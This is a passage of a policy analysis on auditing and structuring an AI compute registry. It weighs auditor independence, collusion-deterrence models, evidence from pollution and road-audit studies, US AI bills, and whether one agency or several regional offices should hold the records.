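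The government has good reasons to keep the cyber test secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that if foreign attackers knew what the test measured, they could work out which attacks the United States can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models to pass it. But these reasons do not justify hiding the whole process. Scale AI published overall results for about 30 models while keeping its questions private. De Mooy notes that US export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. She proposes yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and their outcomes, plus a public log of waivers.

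The White House's own defence is weaker. The order classifies the test and its threshold but not the framework, and an official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hickok writes that outsiders cannot use freedom-of-information requests and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has no role. This probably overstates the restrictions, because the order does not repeal the general laws on freedom of information or the GAO. An outsider could ask the Treasury for the unclassified framework, though the Treasury may withhold trade secrets. The GAO could examine how officials chose the partners.

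Under a separate White House accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors will not check the NSA director's designations or the list of trusted partners.

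## Choosing the auditor and keeping it independent

The companies that signed the White House accord will choose the auditors who examine them. If a registry holder could choose its own auditor, it would probably pick one unlikely to embarrass it. Someone else, usually parliament, should therefore choose the registry's auditor.

### Six possible auditors

| Auditor | Access | Technical skill | Freedom from the holder | Power to publish |
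|---|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Strong, by law | Has to hire or borrow specialists | High if parliament controls it | Strong, except for secrets |
| Inspector general | Strong and continuous | Learns the agency's systems over time | Low, because it is part of the agency | Good while the office is secure |
| Private firm | Whatever the contract allows | High | Depends on who picks and pays it | Often up to the client |
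| University researchers | Weak without a special law | High, but few have security clearance | High unless the holder funds them | Strong, within the terms of their access |
| Rival level of government | Weak unless it gets its own copies | Uneven | High, sometimes to the point of hostility | Strong |
| International body | Only what a treaty grants | High if members fund it well | High | Member states may insist on secrecy |

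A national audit office is usually the best choice to lead the audit, because it already has a legal right to the records and its head can be hard to remove. The US Comptroller General, who runs GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. Audit offices are weaker on technical questions, so they would need engineers from universities or private firms to judge, for example, whether 12% utilisation is suspicious.

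An inspector general works inside the agency all year and may notice a backdated filing within days. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 US inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

A rival level of government, such as a state run by the opposition, has a strong motive to look for favouritism. It also has a motive to publish weak evidence just before an election, so it is better at finding leads than at giving a final verdict. An international body has less at stake in domestic politics, but it needs the country's consent to operate. North Korea, for example, expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009.

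*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine high-risk settings to determine who should audit AI developers. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the possible harm is large or uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors do most of the auditing and the government checks the auditors.

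For AI, the study recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most checks of company governance and security. The study did not measure which arrangements work best. It assumes an arrangement works if the auditor's strengths suit the risks, so its advice is a reasonable but untested starting point.

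Stein and colleagues expect auditors whom a public body appoints to compete on quality, and those whom the audited organisation selects to be lenient so that it hires them again. In a registry audit, the public body is the audited organisation, so an agency that hires its own auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient. Chip locations are sensitive and expensive to check, which favours an independent auditor over a cheap one. The usual argument for private firms, that the government cannot inspect thousands of products itself, hardly applies because there is only one agency to audit.

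### How a holder can capture its auditor

Suppose a private firm earns $2 million a year for auditing the fictional registry, and the agency that runs the registry can renew the contract for another ten years. A harsh report puts $20 million of future income at risk, so the firm has a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes it. If parliament instead picks the auditor by lottery each year from ten qualified firms, a harsh report does not change the firm's one-in-ten chance of getting the next contract. The lottery works only if the agency does not control which firms qualify.

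An auditor can also lose its independence through its budget. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's funding by nearly half. Congress did not adopt the cut, but such a threat may make an office more cautious in its next report. A registry law could fund the audit several years ahead from general taxation. Fees from registered developers are riskier if the developers can negotiate the amount or withhold payment.

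Even a well-paid auditor cannot do much without access. The agency could refuse to hand over a file, classify it, or take months to supply it. A captured government could also withdraw a troublesome auditor's security clearance. The law should let the auditor challenge a refusal in court within days and announce the refusal immediately, without revealing what the file contains. Several people on the audit team should have clearance, so that the work can continue if one of them loses it.

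Officials need to check the auditor's draft report for secrets, but they could use this review to delay or weaken it. Limiting the review to 30 days would help, with a court or a security-cleared parliamentary committee settling any dispute. The auditor's right to publish should not depend on a minister, because an instruction reportedly stopped the US government's own AI testers from publishing.

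Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to control. An auditor who hopes to work for the agency or a large developer may be lenient toward them. A two-year ban on taking such jobs would reduce the temptation, but it would also discourage some of the few engineers who understand training compute from becoming auditors. Higher pay during the audit could partly compensate them for the restriction.

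### When a second audit is worth its price

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) considers a company whose owners cannot observe how well its manager is working. The owners can use a cheap internal auditor, who may take a bribe to protect the manager, and an expensive external auditor, who is honest. They can rely on the internal auditor for routine work and send in the external one at random to deter collusion. In the fictional country, parliament corresponds to the owners and the agency to the manager. An inspector general could be the internal auditor and the national audit office the external one.

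A simplified version of their model gives the number of second audits needed. Suppose the registry contains a serious falsehood, and the officials responsible would lose L if the first auditor reported it. They can persuade the auditor to give the registry a clean report, but a second auditor then checks that report with probability p. If the second auditor finds the falsehood, the officials lose L after all, and they and the first auditor together lose a further F in fines, careers and future contracts. Their joint expected gain from collusion is

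(1 − p) × L − p × F,

so collusion does not pay if

p ≥ L / (L + F).

If L is $5 million and F is $20 million, parliament needs to check 20% of clean reports. If each external audit costs $2 million and each internal one costs $300,000, the average cost is $700,000 a year, compared with $2 million for using the external auditor every time.

The random checks account for $400,000 of that. They are worth the money if they prevent more than $400,000 of expected harm a year. If a hidden falsehood would do $50 million of harm, a chance of collusion above 0.8% a year justifies them.

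The result depends heavily on the penalties. If F is below about $900,000, parliament has to check more than 85% of clean reports, and it would be cheaper to drop the internal auditor and use the external one every year. A fine on the agency adds little to F because taxpayers would pay it, so the penalties have to fall on the officials and auditors who colluded.

The calculation also assumes that the external auditor always finds the falsehood. An auditor who visits 30 random sites has only a 36% chance of finding a fraud confined to two of the fictional registry's 150 sites. Parliament would then need to check about 56% of clean reports, which raises the total cost to about $1.4 million a year. Spending more on each external audit may be better than ordering more of them.

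Checking only clean reports saves money, since officials would not bribe an auditor to write an unfavorable one. But an auditor could threaten the agency with a false accusation, so parliament should let the agency request a second audit of an unfavorable report. If the same minister can remove both auditors, the second may not be honest either, so parliament needs an external auditor whom the minister cannot remove, such as a foreign audit office working under a treaty.

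### What happened in Gujarat and Indonesia

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories have to get a yearly environmental audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different system. The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had engineers repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy.

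Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in smoke). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

Factories were randomly assigned to the new system, so differences between them are unlikely to explain these large effects. But the experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it does not show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the common pool might get much less improvement.

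In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Before construction began, he told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the village's reported spending. The share of missing spending fell from roughly 28% to just over 19%.

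Most of the money that went missing without audits therefore still went missing when an audit was certain. One likely reason is that audits often found faulty paperwork instead of evidence strong enough to punish anyone. Project officials in the audited villages also hired more of their own relatives, which auditors found harder to object to. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the spending had little effect on average.

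The Gujarat results support assigning private auditors to a registry at random and repeating some of their work. The Indonesian results suggest telling the agency that it will be audited, but not which entries, sites and decisions the auditor will examine. They also suggest that closely watched officials may switch to other kinds of favour. For example, if auditors examine every penalty but no exemptions, officials who want to help a developer may give it an exemption.

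In both experiments, a higher authority wanted the truth. Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' reports and could punish factories, and Indonesia's central government sent auditors to villages. The agency that holds a national registry may already be the highest authority in its field, so parliament or a court has to receive the audit and act on it. Parliament also can't close the agency for a month, as a regulator might close a factory.

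Some registry audits are also harder to check than the audits in the experiments. Engineers could test smoke or dig up a road to find out whether the auditors were right. A second auditor can similarly request a signed reply from a chip, but no equivalent test can show whether an official had a good reason to waive a penalty. The experiments are therefore better evidence about audits of chip records than about audits of proper use.

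### The audit rules for AI developers

Under Illinois's new law, SB 315, AI developers will hire and pay their own auditors, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, with little except the fear of lawsuits to stop them. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards, but he notes that it does not explicitly let an agency write more detailed rules. The Gujarat experiment supports his concern, although a few large AI developers under public scrutiny may behave differently from hundreds of factories.

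The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written before the governor signed Illinois's SB 315, notes that the bill did not license auditors and that it would require large developers to file ownership and business details with the state, as in New York. Illinois will therefore have a small registry, but the new audits examine the developers, not the office that keeps their filings. The state's Auditor General could examine that office under general audit powers.

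Two California bills from 2025 focus on auditors' credentials. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could then look for the most lenient approved organisation. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Both bills concern audits of companies, so an outsider who distrusted the state's own records would have to turn to the California State Auditor.

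The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the verifiers that large developers must hire. The centre could write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences. Bullock thinks this could produce much better audits than the Illinois law, if the Commerce Department administers it competently. But the centre could collect fees from the verifiers and the large developers, up to the cost of its work, so part of its budget could come from the companies it oversees.

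A later bill by one of the same sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides the work between two kinds of auditor:

| | Yearly compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
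| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The bill bans financial ties between the developer and its yearly auditor, as well as payment that depends on the audit's result. These safeguards are useful, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Sending the verifier's report to the government and the developer at the same time is a stronger protection, because the developer cannot read the final report before the government does and ask for changes.

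The July bill also improves on the draft's rules for revoking licences by giving verifiers a reason to report problems. Under the draft, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk. The July bill makes an exception if the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would both license the verifiers and keep the register of large developers. The FRONTIER Act does not order an audit of that register. GAO would have to report each year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry, but not from the Under Secretary. If Congress later sent these verifiers to audit the register, they would be examining the office that can take away their licences. The June draft's rules on transparency and verification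 do not provide for an audit of the centre's records either, and the GAO report it calls for is about obstacles to AI innovation.

The FRONTIER Act provides checks on the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model by emergency order. Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days, and the developer can challenge a final order in court. These checks would help reveal a wrongful suspension, but they would not reveal that the department had quietly left a developer off its list.

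State attorneys general could provide a limited check on the agency's incident records. The bill lets them opt in to receive the safety incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, who must give Congress yearly incident totals from 2028. A state could compare its own count with those totals. This would work best if developers sent the reports directly to the states, because an agency that forwards them could omit the same report from both the states' copies and the totals. The bill lets the Under Secretary decide how states receive the reports, and it doesn't give states a right to copies of developers' registration statements.

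## Deciding whether one agency should hold the registry

A government that sets up a registry has to decide whether one national agency should hold it or several offices should share the job. If states received developers' registration statements directly, they could show that a federal register had left a developer out. But two sets of records can also differ for innocent reasons, and someone then has to work out which is right.

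### What a single record adds

Suppose the fictional country had started with five regional registries. One region counts accelerators, while another counts eight-accelerator servers. If the second region reports 50,000 servers, anyone who adds up the regional totals undercounts by 350,000 accelerators. Regions could also disagree on whether training compute includes the answers generated during reinforcement learning. Including them was enough to move the run discussed earlier across a 10^26 threshold.

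Regional registries also count some things twice. A developer may report a run where it has its head office, and the data centre may report the same run where the chips are. Chips that move to another region appear in both registries until the original registry removes them.

A developer can hide a training run from regional registries by splitting it across regions. If it spreads 3 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over data centres in five regions, each regional office sees 6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so none of them asks for a filing. A national agency could add up the five parts. It could also demand records from every site a cloud company owns, whereas a regional office may have no power outside its borders.

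Most of these gains come from shared definitions and reference numbers, which five offices could agree on without merging. The exception is the power to demand records across the whole country. Reaching agreement is also slow, and one uncooperative region can delay it.

### What a single record puts at risk

Someone who wants to hide a project spread over five regions has to win over several offices if each region keeps its own registry, but may need only one compliant director if a single agency holds it. A national agency can probably afford better security, so theft may be less likely, but it would do more damage. A thief would get all 150 of the fictional country's data-centre addresses, instead of the 30 or so in one region's database.

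Merging registries into one agency also takes away an easy check for auditors. When two offices hold overlapping entries and an official changes a date in one, it will conflict with the date in the other. After a merger, auditors have to rely on developers' receipts, outside lists and site visits.

Dividing the registry among five regional offices makes small failures more common but total failure much rarer. If each office independently has a 4% chance of capture in a given year, the chance that at least one is captured is 18%, and the chance that all five are captured in the same year is about one in ten million. Division is worthwhile if a total failure is much more than five times as bad as a regional one. The calculation no longer holds if the same party governs all five regions, because the risks are then not independent.

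### A rule for comparing the gain with the loss

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, is to centralise if

V × H × ΔD > (1 − A) × ΔR × K.

V is the number of serious violations a year, and H is the harm each one does. ΔD is the increase in the share of violations that officials detect in time to prevent the harm. ΔR is the increase in the yearly risk of capture, and K is the loss if capture happens. A is audit effectiveness, the share of the extra expected loss that audits prevent.

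Suppose there are 4 violations a year, each causing 100 units of harm (say, millions of dollars), and centralisation raises detection from 60% to 85%. The gain is 4 × 100 × 0.25 = 100 a year. If the yearly risk of capture rises from 4% to 10% and capture would cause 2,000 units of harm, the extra expected loss is 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 a year. Centralisation then does more harm than good unless audits remove at least 17% of that extra loss.

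| Cost of capture | Extra expected loss a year | Share that audits must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | None |
| 2,000 | 120 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 300 | 67% |
| 20,000 | 1,200 | 92% |

The rule assumes that detecting a violation prevents all of its harm. If officials find half of the violations too late to prevent any harm, the gain falls to 50, and audits must remove 58% of the loss even when the harm from capture is only 2,000.

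### Estimating the inputs

The two-list comparison gives a minimum number of violations, but the true number may be several times higher. If there were 20 violations a year instead of 4, the gain would be 500, and audits would have to remove 58% of the loss instead of 92% when capture costs 20,000.

An auditor can test detection by planting violations with the help of volunteer developers, although real violators hide better than volunteers. If regional offices found 24 of 40 planted cases and a trial national team found 34 of another 40, those results would match the 60% and 85% in the example. But with so few cases, the 95% range for the improvement would be about 6 to 44 percentage points, so the yearly gain could be from 25 to 175.

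The risk of capture is harder to estimate. Suppose researchers studied comparable agencies and found 20 captures in 200 agency-years at central agencies and 8 in 200 at regional ones. The difference would be 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 11. Even if everyone agreed that a capture causes a loss of 2,000, the extra expected loss from a central agency could be between 20 and 220. The count would also leave out undiscovered captures.

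The experiments in Indonesia and Gujarat suggest that audits are roughly 30% to 80% effective. If audits of a registry removed 30% of the extra loss, centralisation would be worthwhile as long as capture cost less than about 2,400. At 80%, the limit would be about 8,300. Even 80% would not be enough if capture cost 20,000. Audits probably work worst where the government itself has captured the agency, which is also where capture is likely to cost most.

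Nobody can measure how much harm a captured agency would do. An agency that favours one developer may reduce competitors' sales, but one that helps a government hide a military or surveillance project could do damage with no obvious monetary value. It makes more sense to try several estimates of the harm than to argue over one. If the choice between one agency and several changes within the plausible range, the government should look for a design that limits the damage, for example by giving the registry holder no power to suspend models.

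A government should also consider how easily it could reverse its choice. Regional offices can merge later, but a captured national agency is unlikely to help break itself up. This is a reason to start with separate offices when the two sides of the rule are nearly balanced.

### Central monitoring of China's air

China's air-pollution monitors provide some of the best evidence that central control can improve accuracy. City governments used to collect the readings and report them to the central government, which judged city leaders partly by the results. The central government then had the stations automated in waves, with deadlines in 2013 and 2014, so that they sent their readings to it in real time.

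*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared pollution reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated its air monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, and the increase lasted.

The air had not suddenly become dirtier, since neither satellite measurements nor readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities jumped at the same time. The stations also measured PM10 with the same equipment as before. Greenstone and colleagues then examined two gases that rarely affected the official pollution index. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change, which suggests that officials had mainly understated the figure that counted against them.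 Of the 74 cities that the researchers could test individually, 33 showed significant under-reporting, which tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

If regional offices in the fictional country understated training compute by 35%, a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would appear as 9.1 × 10^24 and drop below the threshold.

The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from centralisation, because automation, direct transmission to the central government and hourly publication on websites and apps all began at the same time. The central government had also received the data before the reform, but had no way to validate it. The evidence therefore supports preventing reporters from editing the figures more strongly than it supports merging agencies. Five regional registries that received signed logs directly from the chips might improve almost as much as one national registry.

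Better data also changed what officials did. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that the monitors led to more and better-targeted enforcement against local firms, and to less pollution overall. But officials focused on areas near the monitors. According to *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. A national registry that watched only large data centres might similarly push developers towards small ones.

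### Local and central capture

In 2016 China's central government transferred operation of pollution monitoring stations from cities to six private firms it chose. The cities may then have won the firms over with other contracts. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that a city's chance of giving other contracts to the firm that ran its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion accounted for the increase. After such contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite measurements did not. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities concerned.

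Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, offers more innocent explanations. A city may hire the firm to run its local stations because the firm already works there. The satellite data has a resolution of only 10 kilometres, so it may also miss a real clean-up close to a monitor. Yang adds that even if the contracts were bribes, they cost cities more than tampering with their own stations had, so the reform may still have helped.

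At least one case involved plain fraud. Yang describes how people in the city of Linfen blocked the monitors' air inlets and sprayed water on the sensors, which lowered readings by 30% to 50%. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of one of the six firms.

A registry law could ban the company that runs the agency's systems from also working for developers or regional governments. Fisman and colleagues suggest that a comparable ban in China might have discouraged firms from bidding, so the agency might have to pay more for the service.

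Moving power to a higher level of government can also reduce capture. China began transferring environmental enforcement from counties to cities in 2016. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?* uses national data and fieldwork in five provinces to conclude that this can reduce air pollution, more likely because it weakened local elites' influence than because it brought more resources. If centralising a compute registry had the same effect on capture, ΔR would be negative, and centralisation would be worthwhile however much harm capture did.

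American evidence also shows problems with local control, but only in some places. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, economists including Rubin and Zou found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

Whether one agency should hold the registry depends partly on who is most likely to capture it. A regional office may be reluctant to fine a data centre that is the area's largest taxpayer, and a national agency could resist that pressure better. But a national agency is more exposed to a minister who wants to hide a state project.

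### When national governments misreport

National figures can be false too, and there is often no higher office to check them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

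Martinez's estimate assumes that light tracks true growth the same way in autocracies and democracies after he accounts for other differences between countries. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he reports that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the gap. The gap is also wider before elections and in years of low growth, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. If some other difference makes growth in autocracies produce less light, the 35% estimate is too high.

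The study compares political systems, so it cannot give a value for ΔR. Its results for different parts of GDP are more useful to someone designing a registry. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot check. A captured registry might likewise report chip imports honestly, because exporting countries have their own figures, but falsify its records of training runs at state-owned sites. A second record that covered only chips would not prevent the registry from falsifying training runs.

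### The theory of splitting regulators

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model to show that dividing regulatory tasks and monitoring tools among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. To prevent collusion, the government has to make honesty at least as profitable for a regulator as a deal with the company, and competition between regulators can make this cheaper.

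A simpler example than theirs shows one way this can happen. Suppose a developer in the fictional country would gain $10 million by hiding a training run. If one official knows about it, the government has to offer that official more than $10 million to report it, because the developer could match anything less. Now suppose that officials in two separate agencies know, and the government rewards only the first to report. The developer has to pay both officials more than the reward to keep them quiet, so a reward of anything above $5 million is enough. The advantage disappears if the two officials agree to share what they receive, because together they can earn only one reward, and the government again has to offer more than $10 million.

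The model's result depends on the kind of deal regulators offer. The working-paper version, Laffont and Martimort (1994), requires offers to be "safe", which means the company would accept them whatever its private circumstances. A regulator who makes an offer that some companies would refuse may behave differently.

Splitting oversight between regulators also has drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) presents a model in which two regulators leave a company with less of the extra profit it earns from private information, but the outcome is less efficient than with one regulator. For a registry, the drawbacks would include duplicate filings and disputes over which agency should act.

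Laffont and Meleu's *Separation of powers and development* (2001) finds that having separate regulators is more valuable in developing countries, but also more expensive to set up there, for the same reasons. A small country with few independent institutions might have to look abroad for a second registry holder.

### Designs between one agency and many

| Design | Can it find a run split across regions? | Can it expose an altered entry? | What a thief could steal |
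|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Yes | Not without outside evidence | The whole registry |
| Separate recording and enforcing agencies | Yes | Only if the enforcing agency keeps copies | The whole registry |
| Replicated copies | Yes | Yes, if someone compares them | The whole registry, from several places |
| Linked regional registries | Yes, if they share reference numbers | Only where entries overlap | One region's entries, or the shared index |
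| Second holder abroad | Yes | Yes, even if the home government is complicit | Depends on what the foreign holder receives |

If one agency records filings and another enforces the rules, the officials who decide on penalties cannot edit the filing dates. If the recording agency publishes 12 late filings and the enforcing agency publishes six penalties, outsiders can ask about the other six. Officials at both agencies would have to cooperate to hide a late filing.

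The law must state clearly which agency does what. Australia divides the economic regulation of its main electricity market between a commission that designs the rules and a regulator that implements them, but Energy Consumers Australia (2025) notes that the line between design and implementation is not always clear. If two agencies shared a registry, each might think the other was responsible for deciding whether a filing was late.

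Keeping several copies of the registry protects it against alteration but increases the risk of theft. If five institutions each hold a full copy and each has a 2% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is almost 10%. The institutions could reduce this risk by encrypting the copies and dividing the key. Developers should file with each institution directly, as with incident reports to the states.

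Linked regional registries keep their own entries but send a shared index a few fields, such as chip serial numbers, a reference number for each run and the compute used at each site. The index can find duplicates and add up the compute for runs split across sites. It needs strong protection too, although it doesn't have to contain addresses.

Suppose linking the five registries raised detection from 60% to 78% and the yearly risk of capture from 4% to 5%. The gain would be 72, against an extra expected loss of 20 if capture causes a loss of 2,000, so linking would be worthwhile even without audits. If capture causes a loss of 20,000, audits would have to remove 64% of the extra expected loss for linking to break even, compared with 92% for a single agency. Merging the linked registries would then add 28 to the gain and at least 100 to the expected loss. These figures are assumptions, but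 a single agency should have to outperform linked registries, not just unconnected ones.

A second registry holder abroad is most useful when the whole national government is under suspicion. In 2008, for example, the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine-particle air pollution, and US consulates in four other Chinese cities later did the same. Greenstone and colleagues write that the readings were typically higher than the official figures and made the public doubt the official ones. The Chinese government revised its air-quality standards in 2012, partly to regain public trust.

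The embassy measured the air itself, but a foreign registry holder might not collect its own data. A foreign regulator that only stores what the home agency sends can prove that records were changed later, but not that they were false to begin with. It would learn more by running its own landmark servers to check chip locations, or by receiving filings directly from developers that operate in both countries. McKernon and colleagues recommend national registries that follow compatible international standards, which would make it easier to compare filings across countries.

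The foreign holder could also misuse the data or pass it to its country's intelligence services. The home agency could therefore withhold chip locations and send only cryptographic commitments to them.

### State and federal registries in the United States

Linking existing state registries would not give the United States a national one. New York registers developers, Illinois soon will, and California receives incident reports, but none keeps a list of training runs or chips. Several of the large data centres that Epoch AI has found are in Mississippi, Nebraska and Wisconsin, outside the three states with such laws. A federal registry could therefore improve detection far more than merging five working regional registries would.

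Bullock argues that the federal government has much more expertise and money for complex regulation than any state. It needs time to build up technical staff, so he wants it to start before an emergency. He also suspects that practical and constitutional limits may prevent a New York financial regulator from supervising Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

That advantage depends on the department wanting to use its powers. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If a reluctant agency raised detection only from 60% to 65%, the gain in the example would fall from 100 to 20, and without audits centralisation would be worthwhile only if the harm from capture were below about 330. The estimate of capture risk should also be cautious, because the department may at the same time control chip exports,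 license the verifiers that developers must hire, and keep the registry.

Congress could create a federal registry without ending the states' records, but the Great American AI Act draft would probably end them temporarily, because it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just its wording. A court might leave in place a law that only requires companies to register their owners. But New York's act also bans developing a frontier model without a current registration statement, which looks much more like regulating development.

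Bullock would accept replacing the states' rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones, but he thinks the draft blocks far too many other state laws. Replacing only the catastrophic-risk rules would still remove a check on the registry. New York developers must renew their statements every two years, so a three-year break would cover at least one renewal for every developer. New York would then resume with no record of its own from that period to compare with the federal one.

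A better compromise would be for Congress to set one national definition of training compute and one filing format, and to let states receive the same filing directly from the developer. States could not demand different information, so the extra cost to developers would be small. If the Commerce Department left a developer off its register, New York or California would still have the filing and the date it arrived.

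The states should not all receive chip locations. If each of the 50 states had an independent 2% chance of having the data stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 64%. The states could receive full statements about developers but only commitments to the chip entries. Congress could also let state attorneys general act against unregistered developers, so that a federal decision to ignore one would not be final.
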